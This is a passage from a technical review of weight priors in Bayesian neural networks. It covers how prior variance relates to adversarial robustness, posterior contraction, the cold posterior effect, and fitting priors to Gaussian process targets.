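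More measurements would also help most between 0.01 and 0.1. Over that step, the prior's typical slope rises a hundredfold, and the model goes from making predictions that don't depend on the input to classifying 94.5% of digits correctly. Within a narrow range between the two, a lower variance may improve robustness with only a modest loss of accuracy, but none of the four settings falls inside that range.

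Part of the collapse at variance 0.01 may come from the fitting procedure. When all the weights of a four-layer network are zero, changing any one of them doesn't change the output, so the data have almost no effect on gradient descent near that point. The exact posterior at this variance might not give constant predictions.

### What the Lipschitz estimates measure

The prior estimates scale roughly as expected for a product of four layers, which predicts a 100-fold rise for each tenfold increase in variance. From variance 1 to 10, they rise by a factor of 106 on MNIST and 102 on FashionMNIST. From 0.1 to 1, the factors are about 140 and 120. The offsets probably explain some of the excess, since they do not scale with the variance in the same way as a product of weights. At variance 0.01, the pattern implies an estimate near 0.01, which rounds to the 0.0 in the table.

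The sizes of the estimates are less reliable than their ratios. Comparing two images measures the slope only along the line between them, and the steepest direction is almost always a different one. In a single draw from the prior at variance 1, the same layer-by-layer calculation as before gives the gradient of one class score a typical length of about 2,500. The typical slope of that score in any fixed direction is about 90, which is 28 times lower. The measured value of 126 is much closer to 90 than to 2,500. An attacker follows the gradient, so the estimate misses most of the slope an attacker can use.

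Blaas and Roberts acknowledge that their estimate is a lower bound. They do not say whether the prior estimates describe single draws or averages of 100 draws. Averaging would make the slopes about ten times lower but would not change how they depend on variance. The error may be smaller for trained networks. Khromov and Singh compared the two kinds of estimate during training on a small dataset. The steepest slope between any pair of points was 8.8, while the steepest gradient was 19.4.

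The table also shows that the prior variance affects the posterior estimate much less than the prior estimate. On MNIST, raising the variance from 0.1 to 10 multiplies the prior estimate by about 15,000 and the posterior estimate by about 9. Conditioning on the data makes the function steeper than a typical draw from the prior at a variance of 0.1, and much less steep at 10. Ordinary training can also make a network much steeper than it was at initialization. Khromov and Singh found that the steepest gradient grew 63-fold during training in a network with 256 hidden units and 40-fold in one with 65,536.

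### What the theorem covers

Blaas and Roberts support the experiment with a theorem, which Arbel and colleagues summarise by saying that the model's Lipschitz constant increases with the prior variance. The theorem is about an average over networks,

g(x) = ∫ f(x; w) p(w) dw

where f is the predicted probability of one class. It shows that the Lipschitz constant of g is at most the product of the average spectral norms, E‖W₁‖ E‖W₂‖ … E‖W_K‖. This upper bound increases with the variance, but the constant itself need not.

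Under the isotropic prior, averaging over draws gives every class the same probability, here exactly 10% at every input, as in the prior predictive checks. The Lipschitz constant of g is therefore zero at every variance, while the bound rises from about 5 at variance 0.01 to millions at variance 10. Individual draws do get steeper as the variance grows, as the scaling argument shows, but the theorem applies to their average, g.

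For the posterior, the average does depend on the input, and the theorem is more informative. Its proof replaces the average of a product with a product of averages, which requires the layers to be independent. They are independent in the mean-field approximation, but generally not in the exact posterior.

Blaas and Roberts argue that a lower prior variance shrinks every fitted mean and variance. They consider one parameter at a time and show that, starting from the best fit under the old prior, slightly shrinking any single parameter would improve the new objective. But because the parameters interact, some could still be larger in the new best fit. A weaker result does hold. At the best possible fit, the average squared length of the weight vector cannot rise when the prior variance falls. This is enough to tighten a bound on steepness, but the bound does not measure accuracy.

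### Do margins explain the results?

The loss under attack mostly falls as the Lipschitz estimate falls, which suggests that the smoother models are more robust. Blaas and Roberts therefore doubt a possibility they raise, that the margin grows along with the Lipschitz constant, which could leave the guaranteed radius unchanged.

Loss under attack is weak evidence that higher weight variance makes a network easier to fool, because the loss also depends on the scale of the class scores. Suppose an attack makes the wrong class win by 5 points. The loss on that image is about 5. If we double every score, the same attack still succeeds, but the loss is about 10. Loss under attack can therefore rise steadily with the variance even if the attacker can flip only the same set of images.

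The MNIST figures look similar. Most of the loss under attack comes from images that the model gets wrong, so dividing the loss by the share of wrong answers gives a rough loss per error. From variance 0.1 to 1, the loss per error roughly doubles, from 4.7 to 9.6, as does the posterior Lipschitz estimate, from 3.7 to 7.6. From variance 1 to 10, the loss per error rises 2.4-fold, the Lipschitz estimate rises 4.3-fold, and accuracy under attack falls. We would expect this if scores grew in proportion to steepness over the first increase in variance but more slowly over the second.

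Margins therefore seem to be the better explanation, but testing this directly would require the margins themselves, which Blaas and Roberts do not report. They also point out that an attack can miss a perturbation that exists, so the true accuracies may be lower and might rank differently.

### Heavy-tailed and correlated priors

Changing the variance rescales a Gaussian prior but keeps its shape. There is some evidence that networks predict better with priors of other shapes. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) trained ordinary networks without a prior and examined their weights. In fully connected networks, very large weights were more common than in a Gaussian with the same variance. In convolutional networks, neighbouring weights within a filter tended to be similar.

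They then used these patterns as priors. In fully connected Bayesian networks, heavy-tailed priors (Laplace and Student-t) gave lower test error than the Gaussian on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and removed the cold posterior effect. Results for calibration and detecting unfamiliar images were mixed. In convolutional networks, correlated Gaussian priors improved accuracy. None of these results measures robustness to an attacker, and there are reasons, based on the spectral norm, to doubt that either kind of prior provides it.

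The formula a(√m + √n) also holds for other distributions in large matrices, but only if their fourth moment is finite. The Laplace distribution meets this condition, so in a wide network it gives the same spectral norms as a Gaussian with the same variance. A Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom has an infinite fourth moment, and its spectral norms are larger. In a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix with entries of variance 1, a Gaussian gives a spectral norm of about 63. With the Student-t, the largest entry is typically about 85, and the norm is at least as large as any entry. Draws from the Student-t prior are therefore steeper than Gaussian draws with the same variance, and the difference grows with width.

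Correlated priors change which perturbations affect a filter's output most. Fortuin and colleagues let the covariance between two weights in a 3-by-3 filter decay exponentially with the distance between them. Under this prior, adding the same amount to all nine pixels changes the filter's output by 5.0 times that amount, in root-mean-square terms, while a checkerboard pattern of the same size changes it by 2.1 times. With independent weights, both figures are 3.0. The prior encodes a belief that fine-grained noise should affect the output less than broad changes in brightness. This is closer to a belief about functions than anything a single variance can encode, but it helps an attacker who uses smooth perturbations.

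### Sparse priors under attack

Priors that favour sparse networks, in which most weights are close to zero, have a better theoretical case. If an attacker can change every input by up to ε, the input to a hidden unit can change by up to ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. For 30 weights whose squares add up to 1, that sum is about 5.5 if all the weights are equal and 1 if only one is nonzero. Two priors with the same variance can therefore produce networks that differ several-fold in how much this kind of attack affects them. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, the robust classifier was also sparse, relying on a single feature.

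Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026), in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, test such priors under attack. Each weight is normal, but its variance is itself random:

w_jk ~ N(0, τ² λⱼ² ξ_jk)

Here τ sets the overall scale of the layer, λⱼ sets the scale of hidden unit j, and the numbers ξ_jk divide that unit's variance among its incoming weights. These shares come from a Dirichlet distribution, which can favour very uneven splits. They add up to 1, so a larger share for one weight leaves less variance for the unit's other weights. Arnstad and colleagues also cap the variances, because heavy-tailed scales make sampling unstable.

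The networks had 16 hidden units and were trained on a medical dataset of 569 breast tumours, each described by 30 measurements. Their weights were sampled from the posterior by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is slower than mean-field inference but usually much more accurate. Each sampled network was then attacked with one step along the sign of the loss gradient. In the table, an outcome is safe if no sampled network changes its label and unsafe if all of them do.

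| Prior | Clean accuracy | Safe | Partly safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 93.9% | 58.3% | 27.0% | 14.7% |
| Horseshoe (sparse, no Dirichlet split) | 96.5% | 58.3% | 39.5% | 2.2% |
| Dirichlet, horseshoe scales | 96.5% | 62.7% | 34.0% | 3.3% |
| Dirichlet, Student-t scales | 96.5% | 76.1% | 21.1% | 2.9% |

All three sparse priors greatly reduce the share of unsafe outcomes, and the Dirichlet prior with Student-t scales also raises the safe share by 18 percentage points. Accuracy is slightly higher too, so the models are not stable merely because their predictions don't depend on the inputs. This makes the result more encouraging than any result from the variance experiment.

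This is still a small result. The test set has 114 tumours, and the accuracy gap is three tumours. The attack takes a single step, whereas Blaas and Roberts used 20 and kept the strongest of three versions. The Gaussian baseline has one fixed specification, so a better-chosen variance might close part of the gap. Many of the 30 measurements also describe similar things, so a network can drop many of them and lose little accuracy. With photographs, a network has no such short list of inputs to keep. Arnstad and colleagues leave larger networks to future work.

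## Whether data and posterior averaging make up for the prior

A Bayesian neural network predicts from its posterior, so a poor prior need not matter. The data might outweigh the prior, or averaging over many networks might cancel out their individual faults.

### How data outweigh a prior

The log-posterior has one term for each training example but only one for the prior, so with enough examples the data should dominate. Posterior contraction theorems make this precise for data generated by a fixed function f₀, giving the rate at which the posterior concentrates around f₀ as the number of examples n grows.

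Kong and Kim (2024), in *Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors*, prove such a theorem for ReLU networks with Gaussian priors on all the weights. If f₀ has d inputs and smoothness β, the typical error of a posterior draw shrinks in proportion to

n^(−β/(2β+d))

up to a logarithmic factor. A smoothness of β = 1 means roughly that f₀ has a finite Lipschitz constant, and β = 2 means that its slope has one too. Apart from the logarithmic factor, no method can guarantee a faster rate for such functions.

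The theorem places only a weak condition on the weight prior, and the condition does not involve the functions the network computes. Within any fixed range of weights, the density must be at least δᵖ, where p is the number of weights and δ is a positive constant that does not depend on p. Gaussian priors of any fixed variance meet this condition, as do Laplace priors and most hierarchical priors. A uniform prior between −1 and 1 does not, because it assigns zero density to weights outside that range.

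The prior only has to give functions within ε of f₀ a probability of about e^(−nε²). With 60,000 examples and ε = 0.1, that is e⁻⁶⁰⁰, a number with 260 zeros after the decimal point. It is harder to show that some network close to f₀ has weights to which the prior gives enough probability. Earlier proofs used networks whose weights were mostly zero or grew without limit, so they needed sparse or heavy-tailed priors. Kong and Kim instead construct networks with bounded weights, so a Gaussian prior is enough.

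The rate slows as the number of inputs grows. With β = 1, halving the error takes 8 times as much data for a single input, but 2⁷⁸⁶ times as much (a 237-digit number) for 784 inputs. Kong and Kim avoid this by assuming that f₀ is built in stages from functions of only a few variables each. If each stage has β = 1 and at most three inputs, halving the error takes 32 times as much data, however many inputs f₀ has in total.

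### Adapting to unknown smoothness

To reach this rate, the network's width has to suit β, which nobody knows in practice. Kong and Kim solve this by making the width r random too, with prior probability proportional to

exp(−(log n)⁵ r²)

The posterior then reaches nearly the best rate even though the prior contains no information about β, the smoothness of f₀. Statisticians call this adaptation, and it strongly supports the view that weight priors don't matter.

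But the theorem describes what happens as n grows, and this prior on the width is extremely severe at ordinary sample sizes. With n = 60,000, it makes a width of two less probable than a width of one by a factor of about e^484,000. In binary classification, 60,000 labels can raise a model's odds against coin-flipping by a factor of at most e^41,600. The posterior would therefore stay at one unit per layer, and even a width of two could not become more probable than a width of one until n reached about 3.3 million. A milder prior may well work better, but the theorem does not cover it.

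*Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (Castillo and Egels, 2024) achieves adaptation with a fixed width of at least √n. Each weight is a heavy-tailed random variable, such as a Cauchy, multiplied by a tiny scale. For n = 60,000 the scale is below 10⁻⁵², so practically every draw from the prior is a constant function. Making one weight an ordinary size lowers the log-probability by about 121, and because of the heavy tail, making it ten times larger lowers it by only about 5 more. The data can therefore outweigh this penalty for a limited number of large weights, and the rest stay near zero.

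A prior concentrated on constant functions can still lead to near-optimal predictions. However, Castillo and Egels's main theorems use a posterior that raises the likelihood to a power below one, which gives the data less weight than Bayes' rule does. They say this is mainly for technical reasons, and they treat the ordinary posterior separately, with a modified prior.

*Posterior Contraction for Sparse Neural Networks in Besov Spaces with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2025) obtains adaptation to unknown smoothness with priors on the width and on the number of nonzero weights, but notes that the conditions for some of its other priors still depend on that smoothness.

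More data doesn't always make a prior's effect negligible, either. *Posterior contraction for deep Gaussian process priors* (2021) cites a proof that, for some functions composed of simpler ones, Gaussian process (GP) priors learn more slowly than the best possible rate by a factor that is a power of n, the number of examples. If one error shrinks like n^(−1/4) and another like n^(−1/5), the slower one is twice as large after a million examples and four times as large after a trillion. This matters for wide networks because Neal's scaling, which divides the weight variance by the width, turns them into GPs. The scaling also fails Kong and Kim's condition, because the variance shrinks as the network widens.

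### Where there are no data

All these theorems measure error as an average over the distribution of the training inputs. A region with a one-in-a-million chance of containing an input can have an error of 1 everywhere and add only 0.001 to the root-mean-square error. If slightly altered images never occur in the data distribution, errors on them don't count, so the theorems would hold even if every photograph had an adversarial example next to it.

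A linear model shows what happens where the data don't constrain the function. Let f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with independent Gaussian priors of standard deviation s on the weights, and suppose x₂ is zero in every training example. More data determine w₁ more precisely but provide no information about w₂, so the posterior for w₂ is the same as its prior even after a billion examples. For an input with x₂ = 0.5, the prediction still has a standard deviation of at least 0.5s across posterior draws.

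Digit images have inputs like x₂, because some pixels near the edge are black in every training image. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that carefully sampled Bayesian networks can do worse than a MAP estimate on corrupted images, and traced this to inputs like these. The training data don't determine the weights on those pixels. The MAP estimate sets these weights to zero, but posterior samples give them random values from the prior, so noise in those pixels changes the prediction.

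### The cold posterior effect

Contraction theorems describe the limit of unlimited data. To see how good the posterior is at an ordinary sample size, Wenzel and colleagues vary a temperature T in

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

The distribution is the exact posterior at T = 1 and narrows to the MAP estimate as T approaches zero. With a standard normal prior, setting T = 0.01 has the same effect as counting every training example 100 times and cutting the prior variance from 1 to 0.01.

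If the data came from the prior and likelihood in the model, no other temperature could give better average predictions than T = 1. On CIFAR-10, however, ResNet-20 predicted much better below T = 0.1, and the improvement persisted down to T = 0.0001. At T = 1, the average of many sampled networks was less accurate than a single network trained in the ordinary way. For a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, the best temperature was between about 0.01 and 0.2.

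Poor sampling could have caused this, so Wenzel and colleagues tested their sampler on small networks with data generated from the prior. Its results closely matched those of the more exact Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), and both methods predicted best at T = 1. That left the prior and the likelihood as the main suspected causes.

They then repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with normal priors of several variances. The effect appeared at every variance, and at a variance of 0.001 the network predicted poorly at all temperatures. Choosing a better s therefore can't fix the default prior, at least for this network. In their further tests with fully connected networks, the best temperature fell as the networks became deeper or wider.

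The argument that data outweigh the prior usually assumes that the number of weights stays fixed as the data grow, but ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights for 50,000 training images. The prior contributes one term per weight and the likelihood one per image, so the prior has more terms.

### Explanations for the effect

The evidence against the prior is mixed. In experiments by Fortuin, Ober and colleagues, heavy-tailed priors removed the cold posterior effect in fully connected networks, which suggests that the Gaussian prior caused it. But in ResNets, correlated priors improved accuracy and slightly strengthened the effect, so a better prior does not always make T = 1 work best.

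Data augmentation is another candidate. Wenzel and colleagues trained on randomly flipped and shifted CIFAR-10 images, with 162 possible versions of each. These versions contain more information than a single image but less than 162 separate images, and the standard likelihood does not specify how to count them. Wenzel and colleagues mention earlier work that counted each image five times for this reason, which corresponds to a temperature of 1/5.

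In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran HMC on networks of this size without augmentation. They found little sign of a cold posterior effect and concluded that augmentation causes most of it. But augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because Wenzel and colleagues saw the effect in their film-review network, which used no augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues also report that the effect persisted in a modified ResNet with a proper likelihood, although they call that experiment slightly inconclusive.

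*Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) argues that the usual models expect too much label noise. Almost everyone would give a CIFAR-10 image the same label, but a standard Bayesian network treats each label as fairly weak evidence and fits the training data too loosely. Lowering the temperature T below 1 makes each label count for more. In GP regression, though not in classification, this is exactly equivalent to choosing another model, because dividing the log-posterior by T multiplies both the noise variance and the kernel by T. The average prediction stays the same, and the error bars are multiplied by √T, so they shrink.

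If this explanation is right, a prior that favors confident predictions should have the same effect as a low temperature. Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, built such a prior by rewarding confident class probabilities on the training inputs. At T = 1, it nearly matched the performance of a cold posterior. Their prior is defined by a preference about the network's outputs, which no choice of variance for independent Gaussian weights had been able to express.

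Researchers have not settled on a single explanation for the cold posterior effect. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior in the Cold Posterior Effect* (Noci, Roth and colleagues, 2021) shows that a bad prior, data augmentation, and keeping only examples whose labels annotators agreed on can each produce the effect on its own. Most of this work attributes the effect to a mismatch between the model and the data. The posterior at T = 1 is correct for a model that people don't quite believe, and 50,000 images are not enough to make the difference negligible.

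### When uncertainty would rule out adversarial examples

These experiments measure accuracy on ordinary test images. Other papers claim that posterior averaging protects against an attacker even when the individual networks are vulnerable. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) proves that a Bayesian network has no adversarial examples if it meets two conditions.

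The invariance condition requires the network to classify every training point, and every transformed version that should have the same label, with complete certainty. If the two classes are concentric spheres, for example, a network unaffected by rotation needs only one training point from each sphere to classify every point on both. An ordinary network trained on 50 million points from them still had adversarial examples. The relevant transformations are much harder to list for photographs.

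Because the network's output is continuous, each training point has a ball around it in which the network stays confident and correct. The uncertainty condition requires the sampled networks' predictions to differ so much outside these balls that their average is never confident, for example never above 90% for either class. Every input then gets either the right label or an uncertain prediction.

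The theorem follows almost immediately, because Gal and Smith count only confident predictions as adversarial examples. An attack that turns a 95% "stop sign" into a 60% "speed limit sign" does not count. The protection is therefore useful only if the system using the network can handle uncertain predictions.

The uncertainty condition constrains the function prior. Suppose we condition a GP with a squared-exponential kernel on the exact value of f at one point. The posterior variance is 1% of the prior variance at a tenth of a lengthscale from that point, 63% at one lengthscale and 98% at two. The lengthscale therefore determines how quickly uncertainty rises away from the data. If it is too long, the network makes confident predictions where it has no evidence, and if it is too short, the network rejects ordinary test images. Gal and Smith acknowledge that with some kernels uncertainty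 rises too slowly or not at all, and that they have not proved that a network meeting both conditions exists.

ReLU networks without offsets fail the uncertainty condition under every weight prior, regardless of the weight variance or the number of posterior samples. Their scores scale with the input, so if all the posterior draws give a photograph the same label, they all give that label with higher confidence to a version ten times as bright, however far that version is from the training data.

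### The sampling experiment

Gal and Smith tested the idea on artificial digit images whose probabilities they could calculate. They trained a generative model on MNIST, used it to produce 5,000 images of the digits 0, 1 and 4, and sampled a small convolutional network's posterior with HMC. The attack took many gradient steps, each using a fresh posterior draw. The table compares how often the attack and random noise of the same size changed the label.

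| Perturbation size | HMC, attack | HMC, noise | Ordinary network, attack | Ordinary network, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 52% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 97% | 3% |

The attack was far less successful against the sampled networks. They were also much less certain about the attacked images, whereas the ordinary network was very confident in its wrong answers at an attack size of 0.2.

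But noise changed the sampled networks' labels up to eight times as often as the ordinary network's, so averaging did not make the labels more stable in general. The attack did little better than noise, which could mean that no perturbation was more harmful than noise or that the attack failed to find one. A gradient from a single random draw is a poor guide to the average of many draws, so the low success rates are not strong evidence of robustness.

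Gal and Smith also examined dropout, which randomly switches off units and approximates posterior sampling with little compute. It left holes in the uncertainty, regions far from the data where the network was confident about images that did not resemble anything recognizable. Combining several dropout networks closed some of the holes. Even a prior that met the uncertainty condition would therefore need an accurate approximation to the posterior.

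### Slopes that cancel on average

Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, give a different reason to expect robustness. Realistic images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. A network that fits them perfectly has zero loss throughout that part, so the gradient of the loss can only point away from it. The data don't determine the slope in those directions, so for any network that fits the data, another fits equally well with the opposite slope.

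If the posterior gives both networks equal weight, their slopes cancel. Bortolussi and colleagues prove that this happens in infinitely wide networks with independent Gaussian priors when the data lie in a linear subspace, such as a plane through the origin. The posterior mean of a GP is a weighted sum of kernels centred on the training points, Σᵢ cᵢ k(x, xᵢ). For a kernel that depends on x·xᵢ, the slope in a direction v is

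Σᵢ cᵢ g′(x·xᵢ) (v·xᵢ)

where g is the function that turns x·xᵢ into the kernel. If v is at right angles to the subspace, every v·xᵢ is zero, and so is the slope. The result holds for any amount of data and any prior variance.

With a squared-exponential kernel, moving an input a distance r orthogonally out of the subspace multiplies the posterior mean by exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)). The mean shrinks towards zero but keeps its sign, so no such move can change the label, however large it is.

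The linear model with the unused input x₂ has the same property. The average of w₂ is zero, although each draw has a slope of about s in that direction. Bortolussi and colleagues stress that only the average vanishes. A real system averages a finite number of draws, so some slope remains, about s/10 with 100 draws.

Assuming a linear subspace is a more serious limitation for images. The smallest linear subspace containing all the MNIST training images leaves out little more than the pixels that are always black. For varied colour photographs, it is usually the whole space, so the theorem gives no protection. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately on curved surfaces too, because nearby training points influence a prediction most. This is plausible, but they don't prove it.

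Their experiments support the cancellation in a simple case. With data on a line in the plane, the average slope away from the line was 0.013 for an HMC-sampled network with 512 hidden units and 0.123 for an ordinarily trained one. Widening the network from 16 units cut the slope to about a quarter with both methods, so width helps even without posterior averaging.

In the reported MNIST experiments, attacks of up to 15 steps with perturbations of size 0.1 failed on 86% of test images for an HMC-sampled network, 51% for mean-field variational inference and 33% for an ordinary network. The HMC network was less accurate on clean images, at 91% against 98%. Taking 15 steps instead of one barely improved the attack on the HMC network, which is a common sign that the gradients are a poor guide for the attack.

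### What stronger attacks found

*Attacking Bayes* examined the code behind this group's earlier results and found several errors in the attacks. One was averaging the gradients of the sampled networks' separate losses instead of taking the gradient of the loss of their average prediction. Another was converting scores to probabilities twice. With ten classes, the second conversion can't produce a probability above 23%, so the loss hardly responds to the input. Very large scores also caused numerical overflow, which set the gradient to zero for many images.

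After correcting these errors, the re-evaluation found almost no robustness. Accuracy under a multi-step attack fell from the reported 97% to 2.2% for HMC on MNIST, and from 93.8% to 0.1% for mean-field inference. This gives good reason to distrust the 86% and 51% figures above, though it does not directly refute them because they are different results.

The paper also compares newly trained Bayesian networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture. The attacks can change each pixel by up to 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on FashionMNIST and about 0.03 on CIFAR-10.

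| Data | Network | Clean accuracy | One-step attack | 40-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 99.3% | 21.4% | 0.6% |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.3% | 37.2% | 1.1% |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 92.3% | 32.8% | 6.7% |
| FashionMNIST | Ordinary | 92.3% | 34.7% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mean-field | 94.8% | 37.2% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93.5% | 24.0% | 4.7% |

Attacks this large break every network, so these figures alone can't rule out a smaller advantage for the Bayesian ones. But *Attacking Bayes* also reports no significant difference at smaller attack sizes. The attacker used only 10 posterior draws per step, while the predictions under attack averaged 100, so exploiting the slope that remains after averaging doesn't take much effort.

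The networks' uncertainty did not reliably reveal the attacks either. The test mixes clean and attacked images, rejects the most uncertain ones, and averages the network's accuracy over all rejection rates. A perfect detector scores 87.5%, random rejection 50% and the worst possible detector 12.5%. When the attacker first changed the predicted label and then lowered the uncertainty, three approximate methods scored between 18% and 27% on MNIST because they rejected the clean images first. HMC scored 60% on MNIST but 41% on FashionMNIST, so accurate sampling preserved some useful uncertainty only on MNIST, the easier dataset.

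*Attacking Bayes* disputes that the theorem about cancelling slopes explains anything observed in finite networks, and its results support this objection. It does not dispute the theorem itself.

### Work since the re-evaluation

*Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) still lists lower sensitivity to adversarial attacks among the advantages of Bayesian networks. Other recent work treats them as needing a defence. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) uses a Bayesian network trained only on clean data as its undefended baseline, and includes the attack on both label and uncertainty among its tests.

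Arnstad and colleagues found in tumour experiments that sparse priors did better than a Gaussian prior under attack, which shows that a prior can still matter after accurate sampling. But they attacked each posterior draw separately, so the results describe the individual networks, not their average prediction.

Enough data can outweigh a good prior as well as a bad one. In an example from Tsipras and colleagues, a fragile classifier averages many weak features, while a robust one uses a single feature. Each training example favours the fragile classifier by about 0.2 units of log-probability, so after 10,000 examples a prior would have to favour the robust classifier by a factor of about e²⁰⁰⁰ to keep it ahead.

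*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) avoids this problem by including the attack in the likelihood. In linear regression, an attacker who can move the input by δ can raise the squared error from (y − w·x)² to (|y − w·x| + δ‖w‖)². In the paper's experiments, the posterior that uses this larger error for every example was consistently more robust than the ordinary one. The larger error includes the term δ²‖w‖², which has the same form as the penalty from a Gaussian prior but is added once per example, so its total grows with the number of examples n. A Gaussian prior would need a variance proportional to 1/n to match it.

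## Fitting a weight prior to a target distribution over functions

A modeller can turn a belief about functions into a weight prior by first picking a target distribution, usually a GP whose kernel expresses the belief. The modeller then chooses a family of weight priors p(w; ψ), such as Gaussians with a separate variance for each layer, and adjusts ψ until networks with weights drawn from the prior compute functions that resemble draws from the target. The result is still a prior on weights, so the usual sampling methods work with it.

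### Matching with the KL divergence

Flam-Shepherd, Requeima and Duvenaud tried this in 2017. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If f is the list of a network's outputs at a finite set of inputs, the divergence is

KL = −E[log p_gp(f)] + E[log p_nn(f)]

where both averages run over networks drawn from the weight prior. The GP density p_gp(f) has a simple formula. The density p_nn(f) of the network's outputs does not, and its average, the entropy term, is hard to estimate from samples when f has many entries.

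Leaving out the entropy term leads back to the constant function. A GP with mean zero has its highest density where every output is zero, so the first term alone is smallest when the weight prior produces only the zero function. At a single input, if the target variance is 1 and the network's variance is c, the first term is c/2 plus a constant, which is lowest at c = 0. The entropy term adds −½ log c, which moves the minimum to the target variance, c = 1. According to Tran and colleagues, the 2017 method in effect minimises only the first term and stops early. In their tests, KL-based fits improved for a few iterations and then got worse, even with a more careful estimate of the entropy term's gradient.

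Flam-Shepherd, Requeima and Duvenaud (2018), in *Characterizing and Warping the Function space of Bayesian Neural Networks*, avoid using densities. They train a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. It receives the values of a function drawn from the target and learns to return weights that reproduce that function. Repeating this for many functions gives many weight vectors, and the mean and variance of each weight across these vectors define an independent Gaussian prior for that weight. When the target was a distribution over straight lines, the method recovered the correct normal prior on the slope. It also works for targets with no known density, such as random functions of the form a|x + b| + c. But hypernetworks are practical only for small networks and few inputs, and the paper found that variational inference preserved the desired properties poorly in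 the posterior.

### Matching with the Wasserstein distance

Tran and colleagues instead use the Wasserstein distance, here the least average movement that turns network draws into GP draws. Estimating it takes samples from both distributions but no densities. Each round of their algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw a measurement set, which is a finite list of inputs. For tabular regression data they use 100 inputs, of which 70 come from the training set and 30 are random points in the input range.
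2. Draw 128 functions from the GP and 128 networks from the current weight prior, and record their values at the measurement set.
3. Train a small neural network φ, called the critic, to give the GP draws higher scores on average than the network draws.
4. Change ψ slightly in the direction that reduces the gap between the two average scores.

The critic gets 200 updates, each with fresh draws, for every change to ψ. The largest possible gap equals the Wasserstein distance if φ is 1-Lipschitz, so Tran and colleagues penalise the critic when its slope differs from 1. Without a limit on the slope, multiplying φ by ten would make the gap ten times larger. (The critic's inputs are lists of function values, so this limit has nothing to do with how smooth the Bayesian network is.)

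For example, suppose the measurement set is a single input, where the GP's output has mean zero and standard deviation 1, and the network's has mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. The best critic is |f|, which averages 0.80 over the GP draws and 0.40 over the network draws, so the distance is 0.40. Using f as the critic would give a gap of zero because the means are equal. Raising the network's weight variance reduces the distance.

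Sampling from the GP takes the most computation, because the time required is proportional to the cube of the number of measurement points. For CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues use only 32 training images at a time. Using all 50,000 at once would take almost four billion times as long.

The target can cover a range of lengthscales. In most experiments, the lengthscale and amplitude are drawn at random before each function is drawn, so the target is a mixture of GPs. This makes sampling slower but doesn't change the algorithm.

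### Three families of weight prior

The simplest prior that Tran and colleagues fit is a Gaussian with one variance for each layer's weights and another for its offsets. A network with two hidden layers has three layers of weights, so ψ consists of six variances.

The hierarchical prior also draws each of these variances from an inverse-gamma distribution. Each distribution has two parameters, so the prior has twelve for the same network. All the weights in a layer share one variance within a draw, but that variance changes from one draw to the next.

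The most flexible option is a normalizing flow, an invertible function that gives simple random vectors a more complicated distribution. It starts from independent Gaussian weights w and, four times per layer, adds a fitted vector u multiplied by tanh(θ·w + b). This can make the weights within a layer skewed and correlated, though only along the four directions u. The flow needs about eight parameters per weight, and Tran and colleagues use it only for fully connected networks.

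### Results on small problems

When the input has only one or two dimensions, a fitted weight prior can carry a belief about smoothness from a GP to the posterior. Tran and colleagues trained a network on one-dimensional data with a gap in the middle. It was overconfident inside the gap under the default priors, but under the fitted priors its predictions there kept the lengthscale and amplitude of the target GP. On a two-dimensional classification problem, shorter lengthscales and larger amplitudes gave more complicated class boundaries, while longer lengthscales and smaller amplitudes gave boundaries that were too smooth.

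The fitted Gaussian also lowered test error on most of eight small regression datasets, but its advantage shrank in deeper networks. On a protein dataset with two hidden layers, the error fell from 4.38 with the default Gaussian to 3.66 with the fitted one. With eight hidden layers, the default did slightly better, at 4.53 against 4.59, and it also overtook the fitted Gaussian on two other datasets. The fitted hierarchical prior was less affected by depth, with an error of 3.98 on the protein dataset at eight layers.

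### How much of the gain comes from the matching?

The CIFAR-10 experiments used three convolutional networks and no data augmentation. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over four runs.

| Prior | PreResNet-20 | VGG16 | LeNet-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Gaussian | 85.34% | 81.47% | 74.65% |
| Fixed Gaussian, sharpened posterior | 87.70% | 82.25% | 74.08% |
| Fitted Gaussian | 86.86% | 83.34% | 75.15% |
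| Unfitted hierarchical | 87.26% | 86.03% | 75.22% |
| Fitted hierarchical | 88.20% | 87.03% | 76.51% |

The fitted hierarchical prior performs best on all three networks. It beats the fixed Gaussian by 2.9 percentage points on PreResNet-20, 5.6 on VGG16 and 1.9 on LeNet-5. The unfitted hierarchical prior, which involves no GP, beats the fixed Gaussian by 1.9, 4.6 and 0.6 points respectively, so matching a GP adds about one point to the hierarchical prior on each network. Matching a GP adds 1.5 and 1.9 points to the Gaussian on the two larger networks, and 0.5 on LeNet-5, which is within the noise.

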